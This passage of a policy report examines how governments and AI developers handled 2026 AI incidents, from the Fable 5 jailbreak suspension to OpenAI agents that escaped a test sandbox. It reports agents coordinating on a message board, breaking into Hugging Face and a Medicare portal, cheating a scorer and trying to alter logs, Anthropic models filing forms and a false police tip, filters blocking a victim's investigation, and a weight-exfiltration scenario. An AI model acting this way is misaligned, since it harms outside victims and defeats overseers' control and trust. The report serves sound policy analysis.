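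Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check the claim. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models of similar ability, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of the danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public delight at the suspension gave Anthropic's supporters a reason to suspect that the earlier quarrel had influenced the decision.

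#### The legal power

Commerce used its export controls on sensitive goods and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can write privately to a company to "inform" it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

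Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The second lets agencies impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

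The weak point is whether using Fable 5 counts as an "export". Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, while the model itself, the set of numbers that Anthropic calculated in training, stays on the company's servers. The bureau's 2016 guidance held that merely having potential access to a technology was not a release, and the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

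Commerce could answer that a rival may copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has often complained about this practice. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* finds this answer unconvincing because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

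Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

Anthropic complied within hours anyway. Like the laboratories that the FDA told to stop testing for COVID-19, it would have taken a large risk by defying a doubtful order. But the power behind the order was poorly suited to the problem. The letter left American users free to continue, even though a dangerous jailbreak would be dangerous in their hands too. Anthropic shut down access for everyone only because it could not tell which users were American. Rozenshtein added that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers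 needed to fix the fault.

#### How it ended

Over the next two weeks Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the finding, not CAISI's own statement. If it is accurate, the Commerce Department issued the ban because of a weakness in safeguards that its own testers rated highly.

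Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the ban on Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Commerce dropped the licence requirement in return for security commitments. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

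Anthropic published its own promises to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Foreign nationals regained access along with everyone else, so nationality was probably never the real concern.

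Part of the delay came from the lack of an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scale could eventually serve as a trigger, but the companies would be helping to write the standard that officials use to judge those companies' products.

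### Quick action or government by phone call

Frazier and Rozenshtein coined their phrase before the Fable 5 suspension, when writing about the order that a call from Sacks had delayed in May. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise when a threat arrived and would probably overreach. The ban followed 17 days later, apparently after another phone call. Rozenshtein was a law professor when he wrote both articles. He has since taken a job at Anthropic, as a note in Lawfare discloses.

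Other critics focused on the government's use of export controls. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable" power available, used ten days after the White House had disclaimed compulsory licensing. CEPA argued that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted that power to come from a statute with clear and fair procedures.

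Defenders of the suspension point to its speed. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, said at the end of June that officials had protected security "in just two weeks". Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a better argument, that if a jailbreak might give hostile users dangerous abilities, it is prudent to stop access first and argue about the details later. Anthropic could switch its model back on, but no one could have undone an attack made possible that weekend.

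That argument supports a short suspension. Anthropic shut the models down within three days of releasing them, which is fast compared with 2008 or 2020, when agencies left warnings unaddressed for weeks. But comparing Fable 5 with other models on the flaws in a single report should not take 18 days, and the export rules gave officials no deadline. By contrast, a court has only 24 hours to rule when a firm's directors contest a closure under Title II.

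The informal approach had worked better in April, when officials only needed some bankers to come to a meeting. In June a request to Anthropic failed, and officials went straight to a worldwide shutdown because they had no intermediate option. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers, and OpenAI did so. A company that has just seen a competitor forced offline may not regard such a request as voluntary.

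### The five questions for 2026

| Question | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw it first? | Anthropic, before 7 April | Amazon's researchers, by 12 June |
| Who could demand information? | No US agency claimed the power; CISA had a briefing, and CAISI tested by agreement | Officials had Amazon's report and took part in a joint review with Anthropic |
| Who had the power to act? | Anthropic decided who received the model; financial authorities could warn banks | Commerce, under a disputed reading of export law |
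| How long did each handoff take? | Bank chiefs heard on the day of the announcement; CISA still lacked access two weeks later | At most three days from launch to ban; 14 more to partial approval, and 18 in all to the end of the controls |
| What backstop existed? | None, if Anthropic had chosen to release the model | The export ban, after Anthropic refused a request; against a mistaken ban, only negotiation or a lawsuit |

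In April a private company, Anthropic, made the most important decision, which was to hold the model back, and the public bodies reacted to it. AISI's May results showed that a second developer would soon face the same choice. If that developer had released its model without safeguards, a single American commander for AI could have tried to stop it only through the same doubtful export rules that the divided agencies had.

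In June, the problem was the opposite. Commerce could act alone, and it did so on evidence that Anthropic disputed from the first evening. Its export officials could have asked CAISI, in the same department, for a second opinion, but no rule required them to do so before they sent the letter.

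## AI agents that broke into outside systems: the incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was offline because officials feared what a hostile user might do with it. The same day, an AI agent OpenAI was running broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had told it to, and OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until August. By then, more OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

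These agents had already done damage, unlike the models that worried officials in the spring. The damage was hard to find out about because much of the evidence was in the developers' own logs, which outsiders could not see.

### Warnings at OpenAI, May to July

The Hugging Face break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep agents off the public internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

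In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to the spring. Agents in training had tasks they could not finish without files from the internet. In May some began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant only for downloading software, and on 26 May some used that service to get online. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

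On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

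Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. But its own responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. The responders and leaders all worked for one company, so divided authority between public bodies cannot explain this failure. As with CDC's faulty test in February 2020, the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

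### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. According to a chronology by Dubach, the company detected the intrusion itself, through software that uses AI to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI later established that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

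Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that autonomous AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts for the public. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, the only public authority the disclosure mentions, but could not name a suspect because it did not know whose agents they were.

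Safety filters slowed Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. The company first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial AI models, but the models' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Anthropic had strengthened filters of this kind to end the ban on Fable 5. Hugging Face did not argue against the filters, but advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

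OpenAI at first thought it might be a victim too. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had leaked. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, and responders began shutting down ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across OpenAI's name in its own investigation of the same attack.

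OpenAI told the public about the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

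OpenAI would probably have found the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, since its own alarm led it to the stolen credentials. But that alarm came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and it concerned later activity inside OpenAI's systems. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI would have had less evidence to check its suspicion against.

Public bodies had almost no part in handling the attack. OpenAI's account of its first response lists executives, lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research organizations and the affected companies, but no government agency. Hugging Face's report to the police is the only evidence in either company's account that a public body learned of the attack before the press did. The companies managed the technical handoff well by themselves, but neither was responsible for finding out who else the agents might have attacked.

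### What outside investigators found

On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI models can act on their own. Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control when their developers cannot trust them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood.

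The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had shared the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had instead told the public that the agents were trying to solve the test, and wrote in its report that they looked for the answers online. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

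The difference matters for anyone relying on such logs as evidence, because an agent trying to fool a scorer has more reason to hide what it did than one only looking for an answer. OpenAI's report acknowledges that models sometimes tried to alter or erase their own records. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

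OpenAI also limited the outside inquiry to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and June and the activity of 19 July. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the text of their report, but unlike Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, they depended on the organization they were studying for access.

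According to The Decoder, METR had already proposed that AI companies log every such incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face caught its intruders without knowing whose they were. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, noticed nothing at all.

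OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, the agent broke into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The fullest account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November.

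The agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The statistics were totals with no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The agent did limited harm, but nobody at Services Australia had known that an outsider could get in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if his company had not reported it.

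After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of billions of agent runs and found the Medicare case. Its security team had written up the case by 12 August, though Infobae gives 11 August, a difference that time zones could explain. When OpenAI published its report on the lessons of the Hugging Face attack two weeks later, it had still not told Australia about the Medicare case.

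The notice came by email at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checks that inbox once a day. Its staff opened the message at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it. Anyone else who found the flaw could therefore have used it for nearly three months after the break-in.

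The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Those bodies were best placed to ask whether the agents had entered other government sites. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. If the Coordinator had heard on 10 September, they could have asked every agency that week to search its own records.

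OpenAI also had a more direct route to ministers. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on the news aggregator HeadTopics, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived. If that is right, the company's security team had by then known about the break-in for roughly three weeks.

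Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the break-in on 24 September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quoted him as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported his complaint about the delay. The government's own part of the delay is easier to defend, since its staff had to check the flaw and begin repairs before disclosing it. But the emails also show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

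### The delays compared

Anthropic's agents also reached systems unrelated to their tests. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

| Incident | Break-in | Developer knew | Victim or government heard | Public heard | Days between these steps |
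|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though the victim had already caught the intrusion | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9, 0 and 1 (to OpenAI's statement) |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI), Australian dates | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54, 29 and 14 |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | Shortly before the hearing of 6 October | Within 48 hours of giving notice | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | 2 at most before notice |
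| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | At least 91 from the first break-in to publication |

The longest delay in the Medicare incident was the 54 days OpenAI took to notice it. Better monitoring could have shortened that delay, but a faster reporting rule would not have, because a company can't report what it has not found. The 29-day delay that followed is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had the facts and needed nobody's permission to share them.

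OpenAI had already published an apology, which SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on 29 September, when Kwon flew to Sydney to explain those 29 days to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the victims (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said his staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact technical people (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

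OpenAI had some reason to want the facts first. It was working through an enormous volume of old records, and it has since told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents with its agents. A flood of half-checked warnings would take security teams' time away from real attacks. But privately telling one agency that its website may have a security flaw does little harm if the warning turns out to be wrong. OpenAI itself had contacted Hugging Face on 20 July within hours of finding the credentials, when it had only a suspicion.

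OpenAI treated the matter as technical, so its security team wrote to the address that Services Australia publishes for reporting flaws in its website, as researchers normally do. That convention suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not used it. OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had used the flaw and taken files, which made the company a party to the break-in. It had no standing contact at Services Australia of the kind the US Treasury had with the big banks, although its chief executive could get a meeting with the Deputy Prime Minister.

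Kwon said that OpenAI now tells the affected party even if it doesn't fully understand what happened. He said it also monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in an unintended way. He credited these changes for OpenAI notifying New South Wales within 48 hours of a further hack. The state's premier said an OpenAI agent had got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office. One quick notice, given days before the company had to face parliament, is encouraging but weak evidence of a lasting change.

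The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 and spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of possible incidents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar case on Australian government sites. Outsiders can't easily check either company's search because only the companies hold the records.

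### The hearings and the probes

A US Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. The Associated Press had reported days earlier that OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites over the summer. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, senators asked how governments could strengthen their computer systems. They also asked whether Congress needed new laws to hold a developer responsible when its agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

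Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. He expected future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, proposed placing independent researchers inside the companies, with the same access as employees, throughout a model's development. METR and Redwood had a similar arrangement, but only for six days and after the incident. Independent researchers already inside OpenAI might have seen the alarms of 27 June and 5 July, and they would have had less reason than its staff to let the tests continue.

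Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested amending the main American anti-hacking law so that people could sue a developer for losses if its agent carried out a cyberattack. For serious injury or death, he favoured strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was at fault. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, and Senator Chris Murphy planned a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents are responsible for hacking. Hawley complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then deny responsibility for it.

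Penalties would give developers a strong reason to contain their agents, and criminal law usually requires intent, which these companies plausibly lacked. But liability depends on the victim knowing whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know for a week, and Services Australia would probably never have known. A developer that expects a prosecution also has a reason not to search its old logs carefully. The bill would therefore work better if developers also had a duty to look for incidents and report them.

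The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to hand over documents. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Because FTC investigations are normally confidential and slow, this one is unlikely to warn the next victim in time, though it may eventually establish whether the companies misled their customers.

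Australia went further than the United States in responding to its own case. On 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of an urgent review that the government had ordered in September. Companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by an AI system that its developer did not intend. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* described plans for a regulator that could test models independently and impose large penalties. Ministers will also consider changing criminal law to cover serious misconduct.

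According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time could expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce the incentive to stay quiet. The government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027 but had not yet set a deadline for reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report and that, for now, they decided for themselves whether to do so. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation into the Medicare break-in, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

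## Who could act in an AI emergency today

In July 2026 OpenAI could shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers. This would have been harder if the model had moved somewhere else. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe such a case, in which a frontier model that its developer has not released copies itself to rented cloud computers. They say a government should know in advance who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, whom to consult, and which legal powers would let it stop the model.

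Suppose an American developer's AI model has sent out its weights, the numbers that make it up, and a second copy is now running in a cloud company's data centre. The model has not attacked anybody yet. As of December 2026, who could act depended partly on facts that nobody would know on the first night.

### Who would notice

The developer would probably be the first to notice if a frontier model's weights were being sent out of its network. The weights fill a very large file, and transferring it takes time and leaves a trace in the traffic.

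On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, published advice that covers this danger. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, is now called CAISSI because an executive order in September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives much of the detail below.

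| Stage | Practices | What they mean for a model that might copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of staff and organization | Give agents only the access they need, and watch the channels through which weights could leave |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring. 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Plant decoys that raise an alarm when an agent gets outside its limits |
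| Respond | 5. Evidence. 6. Shutdown | Write shutdown rules in advance, including for a monitor that fails or that an agent has tampered with |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Check that logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work |
| Report | 8. Affected parties. 9. Government. 10. The public | Tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near-misses |

The agencies have little confidence in existing defences. They tell companies to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

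Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October suggest that a developer can be slow to act. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

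A company is more likely to notice a model copying itself out of the company's systems than a web form submission, because the model is its most valuable file and the submission is one small event among millions of harmless ones. But a model that can copy itself may also be able to interfere with the logs, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found that detecting a loss of control relies on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Researchers have not agreed which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best, so two companies could see the same behaviour and only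 one raise an alarm.

The cloud company could notice too, but it would see only a customer renting expensive chips and paying the bill. Cloud companies generally avoid inspecting what their customers run. RAND's researchers want governments to improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources, which might help them spot an unexplained cluster of chips. No public body is watching for this today. AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with developers and do not monitor the developers' networks, so officials would probably hear nothing until the developer called or the copy attacked someone.

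### Which agency would own it

In the United States, who could act depends on why the model copied itself. The October practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If a hacker tricked the model into copying itself, the agencies do not count that as the primary cause of a control incident. They would treat it as an ordinary cyberattack against the developer.

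The distinction is useful for statistics and for repairs, since a company that has been hacked needs different help from one whose model has misbehaved. But it would hinder the response on the first night, because investigators might need days of log analysis to learn whether anyone had prompted the model. Hugging Face did not know for a week whose agents had attacked it.

The government has a loose plan for responding to cyberattacks. CISA (2025) published for comment a draft update of the national cyber incident response plan, which divides the work into four parts: protecting the victim's systems, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence, and the victim's own response. Under a 2016 presidential directive, CISA leads on the systems, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads on the attacker, and the Director of National Intelligence's office supplies the intelligence. CISA describes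 the draft as a flexible structure, not a step-by-step manual. The plan splits the lead but names bodies for each part. The October practices name agencies to inform when a model has copied itself unprompted and harmed nobody, but they do not name a lead agency.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, could claim the lead. President Trump announced it in a social media post on 4 October 2026 and made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, its head. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. Condoleezza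 Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, who had helped to weaken the June executive order, are outside advisers.

N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* describes the charter, which Politico obtained. The Force is to propose ways for government and industry to prepare for and respond to threats from AI, in fields that include finance, energy, transport, agriculture and the emergency services. It has 120 days, but Wiles may extend that period or hand the Force's functions to another agency.

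*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members formally adopted the charter at their first meeting on 15 October. That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account, cited by Bloomberg, that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

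The Force has no legal powers of its own. Its members keep the powers of their own offices, as members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council do, but the council has a statutory basis and can designate a firm. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly criticized the initiative for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Of the Force's four leaders, only Ferguson runs an agency that can compel an ordinary company to act, and an FTC investigation takes months. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and has no police powers.

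In a real emergency these limits might matter less than they seem to. The Force could probably get the right officials into a room within hours, as Pence's task force did for COVID-19, because the Vice President and the Defense Secretary are members and it has a direct line to Wiles. But it would depend on the President's attention, as Pence did, and it could not use a power that none of its members had.

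Other bodies have been forming around the Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a second task force, inside the Justice Department, announced on 5 November. It includes the FBI, coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, and is the department's main contact with the Force, so a White House official would know whom to call there about a runaway model. It also takes over the work of a group that the Attorney General created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. Those laws contain the main reporting requirements for American developers.

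### Who must be told, and how soon

American federal law had no general requirement that AI developers report losing control of a model. Under the charter, the Force is to consider whether there should be one.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does a model that copies itself count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only in some cases |
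| New York, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably on terms close to California's |
| Federal cyber law of 2022 | CISA | 72 hours, for the operators of critical infrastructure that CISA's rules cover | Only if the copy attacks one of them |
| The ten practices | NIST's centre and the NSA | None in law | Yes, if nobody instructed the model |
| European code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 5 days | Yes, for companies that signed |

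California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Unauthorized removal of a model's weights from the company and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, though no harm has occurred yet in the scenario. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

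If the model falsified its logs or otherwise deceived its monitors, the developer would have 15 days to tell the state. If the model only used a badly configured network connection, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

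Fifteen days may be reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong, but by then a copied model could have moved many more times. Such a deadline would have been useless to the 2008 regulators, who lost Lehman in a weekend, and it would be useless to officials trying to find a program that can be copied in hours. California's drafters wanted to collect information about serious failures without overwhelming a small office with alerts. The definition is sensible for that purpose, but it was not designed to start an emergency response.

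New York's reporting deadline is much better suited to an emergency, but it takes effect only in 2027. Illinois has also passed a reporting law. A developer in trouble could soon have to notify several state offices, none of which could do much about a data centre in Virginia or Finland.

In October the Force's leaders tried to fill the federal gap by announcing that AI companies had to disclose incidents immediately and that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they did not specify a penalty. Michael got the job of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. At the Force's meeting on 12 November he reported progress on national standards for such reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

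The same meeting turned from threats to incentives, and accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reported that the task force was urging regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report relaying Bloomberg, described a 12-month limit on liability meant to get AI companies to report serious incidents.

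Relief from liability is easy to defend for a hospital that an AI agent has broken into, since the hospital has little reason to report the break-in if a regulator will fine it. Relief is harder to defend for the developer whose agent broke in. It would bring in reports sooner, but it would also reduce one of the few pressures on developers to contain their agents. The underlying problem, as Hoefer describes it, is that a candid report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to read.

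Companies that share details of attacks with one another and with the government also rely on legal protection from a 2015 law, which as of November was due to expire in December.

These arrangements serve victims worst. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at a security company, complains that the October practices leave them exposed. This is a little unfair, because the eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties. But the agencies wrote the document for developers, and it won't help a business that finds a strange program on its servers work out whose model it is or whom to call.

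### Who could switch it off

The developer can shut down the original model, and the agencies advise it to have rules for doing so, but the copy is on a cloud company's computers. In practice the developer's security staff would phone the cloud company and ask it to suspend the account, which it could do at once under its terms of service. This is by far the fastest route and needs no public authority, so the first hours would go well if the two companies had each other's phone numbers.

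Suspending the model's cloud accounts could fail in several ways. The model might have rented computers from several companies, or used other customers' stolen credentials, in which case suspending those accounts would cut off innocent businesses. A cloud company might want proof before cutting off a paying customer. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that an agent can reach many tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not contain it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they wanted more work on revoking an agent's credentials. A cloud company in a hurry might also delete everything, although the October practices ask developers to preserve the weights and the computing environment for investigators.

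RAND's researchers add that containment may not work if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They want developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their response to critical incidents. But RAND found that the industry's frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem, and that nobody had set a clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. A company's plan also covers only its own systems, so it can tell staff to call a cloud company but cannot require that company to respond.

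If a cloud company refused or dithered, American officials would look for a power to compel it. They have several that come close.

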